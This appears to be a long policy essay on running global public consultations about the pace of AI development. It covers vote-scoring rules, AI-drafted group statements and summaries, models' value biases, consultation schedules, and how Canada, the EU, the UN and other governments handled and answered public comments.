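Adding 1 to the votes in favour and 2 to the total makes scores based on very few votes less extreme. Three votes in favour out of three give 4/5 instead of a perfect score, and a statement with no votes gets 1/2. Polis normally groups people who vote alike, but The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* allows groups defined in other ways, so a convener can group people by region.

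Suppose 1,000 people vote in one region and 50 in another. Statement A is "Companies should wait a year before releasing any new model", and 900 people in the first region and 10 in the second agree with it. Statement B is "Companies should wait for independent tests, for up to three months", and 700 people in the first region and 35 in the second agree with it.

If the convener pools the votes, A has 910 supporters out of 1,050, or 87 per cent, and B has 735, or 70 per cent. The product rule reverses the order:

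A: 901/1,002 × 11/52 = 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.19

B: 701/1,002 × 36/52 = 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.48

In the region with fewer voters, four-fifths did not support A, but the pooled figure does not show this. It also does not show why that region had fewer voters. Perhaps fewer people live there, or perhaps the two populations are the same size and the convener recruited badly in that region.

The product does not show that 175 more people agreed with A than with B, or that one of its two rates comes from only 50 people. A score of 0.48 could equally mean 96 per cent support in one region and 50 per cent in the other. Because of smoothing, A would have scored 0.45 if nobody in the small region had voted on it, more than double its actual score. Statements should therefore need a minimum number of votes in every region before they enter the ranking.

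Other rules fall in between. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, a 2023 paper, proposes a formula with two settings, one for how much a group's size counts and one for how much extra weight the least supportive group gets. Different settings produce most of the rules below.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all votes | 87% | 70% |
| Weight regions by the square root of their votes | 77% | 70% |
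| Weight regions equally | 55% | 70% |
| Take the least supportive region | 20% | 70% |
| Multiply the smoothed rates | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The Computational Democracy Project intends its rule to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Even one small group can block a statement if it is united in opposition. This protects Barbados from being outvoted, but it also makes a small region an easy target for a campaign. Sixty coordinated votes against B in the small region would cut B's score from 0.48 to 0.22, while its pooled support would fall only from 70 to 66 per cent.

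*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) also found that, for the same total number of supporters, the product can be higher when most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. Suppose 60 people support a statement, in a population split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60 per cent of each group supports it, the product (without smoothing) is 0.36. If 30 people in each group support it, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, another consultation platform, avoids this by ranking statements by their lowest level of support in any group.

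Blair and colleagues' main objection is that both platforms divide participants into groups only once. If the groups are regions, the score cannot reveal a split between software developers and teachers that exists within every region. They propose dividing participants by their votes on each of the other statements in turn. To score B, for example, analysts would check its support among people who agree that the United States should pause if China does, and among people who disagree. They would repeat this for all the other statements and average the results. In tests on Polis data and on votes from French presidential elections, such scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than those from the Polis method.

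*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, a 2025 paper on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, combines two methods of listing points of agreement. The first list contained statements with high support in every demographic group. The second was made with an algorithm developed for Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, and contained statements whose support did not depend on which side people were on. The organisers kept any statement that was on either list.

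How much a small region's opposition should count is a political choice that no formula can settle. A convener can use a formula to decide which statements to print first, as long as the report shows the number of votes and the level of support in every region beside each statement.

### Letting a model write the common position

Language models can also draft text that a whole group might accept. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the one with the best overall ranking. Members then criticise it, and the first model writes a revised version.

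More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' opinions also tended to move closer together. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The results were similar in a group that resembled the British population.

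The 56 per cent preference is fairly modest, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. All the participants lived in one country and wrote in one language. The results therefore suggest that a model could help a discussion group draft its conclusions, but they are weak evidence that it could write a common position for people in China, Kenya and the United States.

A system that selects statements for their predicted popularity might favour vague ones. Nearly everyone could accept "AI should develop at a responsible pace", but a government could do almost anything and claim to have followed it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that highly ambiguous statements did not even win over people who were initially opposed, and that they made supporters less enthusiastic. Drafters who want broad support would do better to look for a specific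 compromise, such as a three-month limit.

Summaries of large consultations are riskier because most participants never see the draft. Weinberg warns that AI tools tend to drop uncommon views, make people sound more united than they were, and adopt the framing of whoever speaks the majority language. In his hypothetical example, participants in a health consultation disagree over whether to put rural clinics or city hospitals first, but the summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". A summary of a consultation on the pace of AI development could similarly report majority support for "stronger safeguards" and omit that some people want a wait before training while others want one only before release.

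Weinberg's cases are hypothetical, so they do not show how often this happens, and measuring it is difficult. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than how to judge a summary meant to reflect every opinion in a political debate. The F1 scores for Consult and CAT measure how accurately the tools code answers, but a model could still write a misleading summary of correctly coded answers.

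Weinberg wants independent testers to check whether AI tools preserve dissenting and uncommon views as well as people do, and wants any tool that fails to be barred. A convener could run a simple version of this test on a copy of the file. For example, it could add 20 invented answers raising a religious objection to superhuman AI in each of five languages, run the whole process, and see whether the objection is still recognisable in the draft report. Human analysts would work through the same file for comparison.

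### Whose values the summariser brings

Religious objections would be a good test because the models are so secular. The Economist tested 25 models for a June 2026 investigation that Landemore cites, using the World Values Survey, which researchers have used since 1981 to compare beliefs around the world. One question is whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The answers place each model on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to personal freedom.

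Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, went beyond even Sweden. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries. The closest, a model trained only on texts published before 1931, was still less traditional than people there. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country in the survey.

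A convener may not achieve balance by pairing an American model with a Chinese one. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist in Chinese models too. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analysed The Economist's results, found that choices made in training were a better predictor of a model's values than the company behind it.

The Economist asked these models for opinions, in English, so its results don't show that they summarise other people unfairly. A secular analyst can describe a religious argument accurately. Landemore reports a more worrying finding in Noema, that the models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. If they also do this when they summarise, they will replace unusual reasons with familiar ones. They might put someone who objects to superhuman AI because only God should create minds under "ethical concerns", next to someone worried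 about copyright. People from the region concerned are the most likely to notice such mistakes, so they should review the themes before any model starts counting answers.

### Keeping disagreement in the report

Participants can help correct some mistakes if the convener shows them the draft before publication. The convener could ask everyone who left contact details whether they can find their view in the draft and whether the draft states it fairly. Participants should not be able to rewrite other people's views, or the most persistent would edit the report. The convener would correct what it can and publish the share who answered "no" in each region. The draft has to be translated into languages participants read well, which is expensive, so conveners may be tempted to skip this step.

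Giving each region its own chapter keeps the largest region from dominating the report. Landemore suggests breaking down the results of a global consultation by region, and expects, for example, more emphasis on individual privacy in the West, and on development and on control of data in Africa and India. The chapters should use the same headings and questions so that readers can compare them, and each regional host should approve its own chapter. Each chapter should also report disagreements within its region, so that it doesn't imply a false consensus.

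Minority statements give people whose view lost everywhere a place in the report. Before anyone votes, the convener could promise space for any position supported by, say, 10 per cent of participants overall or 25 per cent in one region. In an assembly, the members who hold the view can write the statement. After an open call, analysts can assemble it from people's own words and ask several of them to approve it. People who want nobody ever to build superhuman AI would probably qualify, and people who want no waiting period might too.

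A government that dislikes the main findings can quote the minority statements and claim that the public is divided. Printing the level of support at the top of each statement makes this harder. Leaving the minority out would give its members a good reason to reject the whole report.

The most useful protection is probably a link from each finding to the comments it is based on. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes workshops with 35 people from civic organisations, in which participants wanted clear explanations of how a process had reached its results. BCause, one of the tools from the project, turns a meeting transcript into a map of the arguments, so that people who were not there can examine the discussion.

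For written answers, a numbering system is enough to trace findings back to their sources. Every contribution gets a number when it arrives, and the coding table records its themes and whether a person or a model assigned them. Each finding in the report then links to the numbers of the contributions that support it. A sceptical diplomat who reads that people in small states want inspections can open the original comments to check. Software can also check that every quotation in the draft appears word for word in the comment it cites, which catches any that a model has invented.

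Participants could use the same numbers to check how the software classified their answers, as Weinberg recommends, and to see which findings drew on those answers. They would also learn if their answers fitted no theme. In the main phase of the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers "none of the above", a low share for a coding exercise but still about 3,200 answers. The convener could publish such answers as a separate list, after removing names and other identifying details.

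## Working to a deadline

Conveners usually have less time than they need to test translations, code answers and show participants a draft. Summit organisers fix their dates long before anyone plans a consultation. For example, diplomats will meet in New York on 3 May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue, and a report that reaches them in June will be too late to affect that meeting.

Companies continue developing AI while a consultation on the pace of development is open. If a company is due to start training a model in January, someone can argue for a delay in December while the decision is still open, but by February the training may have already started.

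### What has to wait for what

The team has to finish six steps in order: writing the questions, translating them, recruiting participants, collecting their answers, sorting the answers into findings, and showing participants the draft report. Translators can't finish while the questions are still changing, and analysts can't finish counting themes while answers are still arriving. Project planners call this sequence the critical path, because a week's delay in any step delays the report by a week.

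Some of the work can start early. Regional hosts can look for volunteers while translators work, although the hosts can't send a proper invitation until they know the subject, the dates and the pay. Analysts can start on a codebook before the last answers arrive, as long as they revise it afterwards.

More money shortens some steps. Twelve translators can produce 12 translations in about the time one translator needs for one. But money does much less to speed up a volunteer group that has to call a meeting, agree on an answer and write it down. The public response period is nevertheless the easiest to cut, because cutting it doesn't force the convener's staff to work faster.

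### Eight weeks or nine months

Suppose the UN wants to ask people in five regions the six earlier questions about waiting periods, inspections and acceptable harms. An eight-week consultation starting on 4 January 2027 would end on 28 February, nine weeks before the New York meeting. A nine-month consultation starting the same day would end in early October, too late for the New York meeting, the Swiss summit in June and the September review of the Global Digital Compact, but in time for the G20 summit in December.

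The durations in both schedules are illustrative, with two exceptions in the longer one. The six weeks for written answers match the UN's 2026 questionnaire, and the 11 weeks for the assembly match the Global Assembly of 2021.

| Week | What the team does in the eight-week version | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapts the six questions and writes a briefing, which a supporter and an opponent of a slowdown check | A first round in which people say what worries them before seeing any options |
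| 2 | Translates everything into the UN's six official languages and asks five speakers of each to explain the questions | All other languages, and a second test after corrections |
| 3 | Opens an online call and asks hosts it already knows to invite people | Selection by lottery, and most people who are offline |
| 4 | Holds an online meeting for each region and surveys 1,000 members of commercial online panels | Meetings in person, and a random sample |
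| 5 | Closes the call and builds a codebook from the early answers | Extra time for groups that have to consult their members |
| 6 | Codes the answers with language models, checks a sample from each region and drafts the report | Close reading of most answers |
| 7 | Translates a short summary and gives participants five days to comment | A check of the full report, and hosts' approval of regional chapters |
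| 8 | Corrects the report and publishes it | A second check |

The longer version includes two rounds of questions and an assembly.

| Weeks | What the team does in the nine-month version |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Writes one open question about the speed of AI development, translates it into 12 languages and signs up hosts |
| 4–6 | Collects the first answers in every region |
| 7–9 | Turns people's concerns into specific options and has both sides check the briefing |
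| 10–13 | Translates, tests and corrects the full set of questions |
| 14–19 | Runs the open call, regional meetings in person and a random survey of 1,000 people |
| 20–22 | Codes the answers and prepares the main arguments for the assembly |
| 23–33 | Brings together 100 people, whom it has recruited by lottery since week 7, to deliberate online |
| 34–35 | Drafts the report, with a chapter for each region |
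| 36–37 | Shows the draft to participants in all 12 languages |
| 38–39 | Makes corrections, adds minority statements and publishes |

After either consultation, the convener could report which arguments people made about a waiting period and which organisations would support one. After eight weeks, it could not say what people in each region worry about most unprompted, because it wrote the options itself. It also could not give percentages for any region's public, because people chose whether to join the online panels. It would have no evidence of what people conclude after hearing from experts and one another. If most participants approved the summary, the convener could claim only that it satisfied those who read one of six languages and were online that week.

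In the longer version, some of the answers would be eight months old by October, and a major release or accident might have happened since. The convener could ask the survey sample two of the six questions again in week 36 and print both sets of results. If the answers had moved a lot, governments would know to treat the other answers with caution.

### Canada's 30 days

Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted the public on a new national AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, the most in the ministry's history, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). They sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six per respondent, so a typical respondent probably skipped most of the form. Meanwhile, a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports.

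BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to present the strategy by the end of 2025 but later postponed it. ISED published its summary of the responses on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026). The strategy followed on 4 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The public therefore had about one month of the eight-month process to respond.

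ISED says that language models made the analysis months faster, but the summary still came out 94 days after the consultation closed. Checking the models' work can't account for most of that time. In the British test on disability benefits, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check the coding of an answer, and at that rate ten people could check 64,600 answers in about 34 hours each. Waiting for the task force, writing the report and getting officials to approve it probably took longer. The UN would face similar delays, and perhaps longer ones if several governments had to approve the text.

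More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the consultation, according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, a statement from ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups. In the letter, reproduced in BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, the signatories asked for a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a new survey without leading language. They refused to take part because they believed the government had already decided on the outcome and wanted the appearance of public support.

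The signatories' complaint about the survey has some merit. One question asked what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium", and none of the 26 asked whether AI should develop or spread more slowly. Extending the deadline by three months would not have fixed the questions, so it would have met only one of their demands.

Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and anyone with a full workload. She notes that the task force's reports came out months later than planned, while the public got no extension. ISED's figures fit her argument about resources, but they can't show that the deadline was the cause. Of the respondents who named their sector, 35 per cent worked in technology or cybersecurity. Only 7.6 per cent of those who gave their organisation's location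 were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

The haste also showed in the summary. BetaKit points out that it includes claims about what respondents "strongly emphasized" without giving the number who did. Scassa reports that her colleague Michael Geist ran the task force's reports through two language models and concluded that the government had softened the results to suggest a consensus. He could do this because ISED had promptly published the reports and the raw answers. Apart from removing personal details, publishing the data takes little time, so even a convener with only eight weeks should be able to do it.

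The critics launched their own consultation on 21 January 2026, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). People could send a basic or more expert submission, or hold a small gathering. Scassa gives 15 March as the closing date, so participants had more than seven weeks. The consultation drew 65 submissions, according to the title of Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. Some came from groups, so more than 65 people took part, but the government's own consultation heard from far more people in less time. More people probably respond when the convener has a decision to make and the means to publicise the consultation.

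### A summit panel and a code written in rounds

In 2023, Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI during the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Eleven members of the public, chosen to reflect a range of backgrounds, attended and discussed talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit. Their recommendations included a global governing body for AI and a central role for citizens in governing it.

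The panel showed that people with no special knowledge can agree on recommendations within a week. However, eleven people cannot represent a country, and a group that small could have reached different conclusions with one or two different members. The recommendations also came too late to inform the Bletchley Declaration, which governments published on 1 November, the summit's first day. The panel presented its recommendations on 3 November, after the summit had ended. If the organisers had held the panel two weeks earlier, officials could at least have read the recommendations before finishing the declaration.

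The European Union used several short rounds to write its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts.

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Time to comment |
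|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

The final version of the code came out ten weeks after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose AI took effect. As in Canada, the organisers gave participants short, fixed deadlines but missed their own.

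Holding several rounds lets participants see what changed and object before the text is final, but it also favours organisations with the resources to read each new draft within two weeks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that the model developers had privileged access through separate workshops. Civil society groups also objected when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the main list of risks to an optional one. Some separate meetings were reasonable because the chairs had to understand what companies could do in practice, but publishing full notes would have helped everyone else respond.

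### Comparing speed and cost

Belgium organised a slower national panel in 2024, during its EU presidency. Sixty people chosen at random met for three weekends to learn about AI in Europe and deliberate, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*. The table compares this panel with the other cases. Its last column is a rough ranking based on what organisers have to pay for, because their budgets are not available in a form that allows a fair comparison.

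| Case | Participants | Time for participation | Likely cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI interviews, 2025 | 80,508 | One week | Very low: computing and analysis |
| Canada's open questionnaire, 2025 | Over 11,300 | One month | Low: publicity and analysis |
| EU code, 2024–2025 | About 1,000 | Just over nine months, in rounds | Medium: meetings, drafting and repeated analysis |
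| People's Panel, 2023 | 11 | Less than a week | High: recruitment, facilitators and expenses |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | High: recruitment, travel and facilitators |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | 11 weeks | Very high: local hosts, interpreters and $600 stipends |

The third column leaves out preparation and analysis, which can take longer than participation. Anthropic finished its interviews in a week but published the findings about three months later, and ISED took roughly as long to produce its summary. Neither case suggests that an international team could turn thousands of answers into a reliable report in the two or three weeks the shorter schedule allows. The team could improve its chances by accepting one written answer of up to 100 words from each person and using multiple-choice questions for the rest, but it would then learn less about people's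 reasons.

### Landemore's three tiers

In her August 2026 essay in Noema, Landemore proposes holding three consultations at different speeds, to have both a fast consultation and a careful one. Participants in the second and third could revise the result of the one before.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months. Landemore has in mind a short statement that much of the world could endorse, a kind of global constitution for AI.

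In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. They would test the draft's recommendations, replace some and correct the reasons the models gave. In the third, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A final global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the UN to convene it, so that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started.

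If AI develops as quickly as she fears, the world would at least have the first draft; with more time, the slower tiers would take over. She does not expect the result to be legally binding and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

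The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and has never amended it, and some of the Declaration's authority comes from that stability. Governments are unlikely to give the same weight to a draft that an assembly may replace next year. If they do start to rely on it, replacing it will be harder.

Even a draft with no official status could set the agenda for later participants. The software's suggestions seem to have influenced reviewers in the British coding tests in a similar way. Landemore's opening questions let people raise the pace of AI development but don't ask about it. If few people mentioned it, the draft would probably omit it, and people in the second tier would have to notice it was missing before they could add it.

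A convener could test for this by giving the draft to half of the second-tier groups, chosen by lottery, and only the questions and briefing to the rest. If the groups without the draft raised subjects that the others never mentioned, the third-tier assemblies should receive both sets of recommendations. The convener could also have the draft lapse after, say, 18 months unless a later tier had adopted it. Governments that wanted to keep the text would then have a reason to hold the later tiers.

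Another objection is that people gain more from an assembly than a list of recommendations. DemNext's *New Paper* summarises research that treats deliberation as practice in reasoning, listening and reflecting on one's own views. The researchers warn that too much automation could make assemblies run smoothly while removing the friction that makes them valuable. People in Landemore's first tier would get little of this practice, because they would talk only to a chatbot. Her second tier would provide more, though the AI facilitators would have to let people work through some disagreements themselves.

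A provisional result may be better than none, partly because governments will meet in New York in May 2027 with or without it. A rough account of chatbot users' hopes and fears, labelled as such, would tell them things they would not learn from companies and campaign groups. But governments might treat the first tier as sufficient and never pay for the others. Landemore is still appealing to companies and governments for the money, and the first tier is the only one that companies could easily run alone.

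It also matters whether a government could reverse a decision based on the draft. A government could introduce a temporary waiting period and drop it if a later assembly disagreed, but it could not recall a dangerous model once people had copied it. This seems to favour acting on provisional results only when they call for caution. Opponents of a slowdown would reply that delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a delayed treatment. It would be safer to use the first tier to find out what people disagree about and the second to let them deliberate on it. The first draft would then be a list of questions and competing answers, which is less likely than a constitution to settle the matter too early.

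### Preparing before there is a deadline

A convener can do much of the slow work before anyone announces a summit. The most ambitious option is a standing panel, chosen by lottery, that organisers can call on repeatedly. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI. It also cites a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

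Vergne goes further in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* and argues that lottery panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with AI. His examples are better evidence that ordinary people can handle complicated subjects than that they can do so quickly. In one of them, France's climate convention, 150 members produced 149 proposals, but this took seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. A standing panel would save time on recruitment and basic training, but its members would still need time to hear evidence and discuss it.

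Suppose the UN kept a panel of 600 people from all five regions and replaced 200 of them each year. Members would already have devices, interpreters and a basic understanding of how companies train models. Organisers could draw 100 of them in the first week of the shorter schedule and hold a session every weekend in weeks 3 to 5. The convener could then report what a varied group concluded after hearing evidence, which it could not do in eight weeks if it had to recruit everyone from the beginning.

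A standing panel has drawbacks. Its members gradually learn more about AI than most people know, and may start to think like the experts they meet. Companies and governments also have up to three years to identify members and put pressure on them. Replacing a third of the panel each year limits both problems, and the convener can put the same questions to new and experienced members to see whether their answers differ. The convener also has to pay for staff and local support in months when the panel doesn't meet.

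A cheaper option is to use assemblies that already exist. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests an expert body with money to commission them to discuss AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider the environmental effects of AI. Its members would be available sooner than those of a new group, but they would not have been selected to reflect the range of opinion on AI, so the organisers would need to survey them first and perhaps add a few people whose views were missing.

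Translators can also prepare a glossary in advance, with tested wording in each language for terms such as "risk", "safety" and "frontier AI", and notes on how people are likely to misunderstand them. They would still have to work on each new question, but they would already know about ambiguous words such as *seguridad*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The glossary needs a review once or twice a year because the vocabulary of AI changes quickly.

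Governments and regional hosts could agree on a set of core questions during a quiet period. This would save a week or more of drafting and make it harder to accuse the convener of choosing words to suit the latest crisis. Each consultation could then add two or three new questions. A good core question describes a situation instead of naming a model, since few people will remember a particular model in two years.

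Finally, the convener could ask the core questions in short rounds every few months, as the Collective Intelligence Project did with seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025. A government preparing for a summit would then have recent answers even if it had no time for a special consultation. If opinion shifted after a serious accident, the next round would show whether the shift had lasted. The convener has to recruit people in the same way each time, or it may mistake a change in who answered for a change in what people think.

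## What decision-makers do with the result

The convener's options for the finished report depend partly on the mandate, which is its promise to participants. A clear mandate lets people judge whether taking part is worth their time, and lets journalists and campaigners check afterwards whether the convener kept its promise.

### What a convener can promise

A convener can safely promise only what it controls. The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue cannot promise that any company will wait before training its next model, but they control the meeting's agenda and their own reports, so they could promise an hour in New York to discuss the findings and a written answer to every recommendation by a stated date.

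Cambridge, Massachusetts, was better placed in 1976, during a dispute over whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for splicing genes from one species into another (Observer, *When the Future Came to City Hall*, 2026). The mayor feared a plague. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who held hearings for months. They let the research go ahead under safeguards close to those that scientists had recommended after a conference the year before. According to the article, these rules attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge, though the universities must have helped too. The laboratory was also within the city's limits, whereas a company that dislikes one city's rules on AI can train its models elsewhere.

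A government can do more harm by promising too much than by promising little. President Emmanuel Macron told the members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government later weakened others. At their last session, members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland's government made a more modest promise to its Constitutional Convention, which started work in 2012. It said it would reply to each recommendation within four months and, if it agreed to change the constitution, say when it would hold a referendum.

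Companies can make binding promises about their own conduct. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that a global citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. That would let the public make real decisions, but only about one company.

A good official reply deals with each recommendation separately. Suppose a consultation on the pace of AI development produced the four recommendations below. The UN co-chairs could answer them like this (the answers are invented):

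| Recommendation | Decision | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should wait for independent tests, for up to three months | Passed to governments | The UN cannot bind companies | Governments discuss it in March, and the co-chairs report who objected |
| Inspectors from several countries should check the wait | Accepted in part | Governments will study inspection but have not agreed to give access | The scientific panel publishes a brief by June |
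| Companies should test a model in every language they sell it in | Accepted as a proposal | No government objected | It goes into the draft text for New York |
| Nobody should ever build superhuman AI | Rejected | Most governments oppose a permanent ban | The report prints the minority statement and its level of support |

The last row is a proper reply even though the answer is no, because participants learn who refused and why. They would learn nothing from a reply such as "We have noted this concern." The co-chairs should also publish an update a year later, because governments can accept a recommendation and then quietly drop it.

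### How three governments replied

Aaronson and Moreno's 2025 comparison of Australia, the United States and Colombia is the most detailed evidence on what governments do with public comments on AI. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries because they are in different regions and had published the comments they received. They asked the same five questions about each:

- How and when did the government approach its citizens?
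- What material did it give them to help them answer?
- Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of people?
- Who took part?
- Did it give evidence that it had used the answers?

The researchers listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves. They also read the official documents and looked for signs of publicity. Finally, they rated each government on IAP2's participation scale, adding the levels "acknowledge" and "responsive" between "consult" and "involve".

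| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comments | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies and private sector | 106 | 30 | 18 |
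| Universities and think tanks | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits and civil society | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Official result | Interim response, 17 January 2024 | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

Few people responded to any of the three consultations. Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 residents, Colombia one for every 700,000 and the United States one for every million. All three governments relied mainly on official websites and did little to publicise the call for submissions. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media five days before it closed, and did not attach the draft it wanted comments on. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

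Australia made more effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall that together attracted 549 people, slightly more than the number of written submissions. The consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more eager to comment.

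The governments also replied differently. In January 2024 Australia's industry department published a summary of what people had told it and what it planned to do. The department answered some submissions individually, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous member of the public. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, which worked until September 2024.

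On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, Alan Davidson, then head of the NTIA, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns". According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency told the White House in July that it had asked for comments but did not show how they had influenced its conclusions.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed and said that citizens' comments had "improved" it. The roadmap had the same structure and content as the draft, and no changes were marked. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied by email that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones, but it did not identify any of them. A small team can read 73 answers in six days, so the speed is weak evidence that the comments were ignored. A marked-up copy of the draft would have shown what, if anything, had changed.

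Aaronson and Moreno rated all three governments the same. Each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none was "responsive", because in their view none had really changed its policies after reading the comments. The rating seems harsh on Australia, whose reply they describe in some detail, and it treats being responsive as agreeing. A government keeps the promise to report back if it answers every recommendation with good reasons, even when it rejects them all, but not if it changes a policy without explanation.

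Their seven recommendations are for governments to:

- teach people about AI and provide clear background material
- maintain comment portals, with a named contact who shows how officials responded
- publicise calls widely through people whom the public trusts
- hold regular online town halls
- try newer methods such as hackathons and public challenges
- include people without reliable internet access and other under-represented groups
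- respond to what people tell them

Most of these measures would bring in more or better comments, but the study's most serious finding is about what officials do after receiving them. Advertising a call for comments more widely could make matters worse if more people then receive no answer. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32 per cent of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

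The method has several limits. It relies mostly on what governments published, so it can establish that officials did not show that comments influenced them, but not that the comments had no influence. Someone at the NTIA may have changed a paragraph after reading a comment and never recorded why. The researchers classified respondents systematically, but not their requests, so they cannot say what share of requests each government met. The three calls were also about different subjects, and an agency writing a report on downloadable models could offer respondents less than a department planning new safeguards.

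The table makes the comparison of respondents look stronger than it is. Colombia's form asked people for their sector, so a professor writing for herself counted as academia, whereas in the United States she could have counted as an individual. Some Australian percentages in the text also differ from those in the researchers' own table, though the counts in that table add up to the 447 published submissions. The researchers chose countries that publish comments, so less open governments may do worse.

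### What the UN consultations changed

The UN's 2026 consultation had a wider reach than these governments' consultations, but it also left unclear whether comments affected decisions, since no official document traces a change in the Geneva agenda to a submission.

The co-chairs' summary, released on 8 September, gave them a second chance to use the written submissions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by Joris de Mooij of New York University, describes it as an 18-page account of how the process unfolded and where it should go next. One of the summary's recurring themes is protecting children from harm caused by AI. No cluster title on the Geneva agenda mentioned children, so the theme probably came from participants rather than from the diplomats' original plan. Readers cannot tell whether it came from the written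 submissions, the preparatory meetings or the two days of speeches.

In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. It will continue with a meeting in New York, but the General Assembly had already scheduled that meeting when it created the Dialogue, so the requests were not the cause. An assessment of a consultation should therefore consider what would have happened without it, as well as whether respondents got what they wanted.

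Participants in the UNESCO consultation had asked the UN to highlight disagreements as well as agreements. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". That phrase could cover almost any dispute about AI. A government preparing for New York would learn more from a list that named specific disagreements, such as whether inspectors should have access to unreleased models, and the groups on each side.

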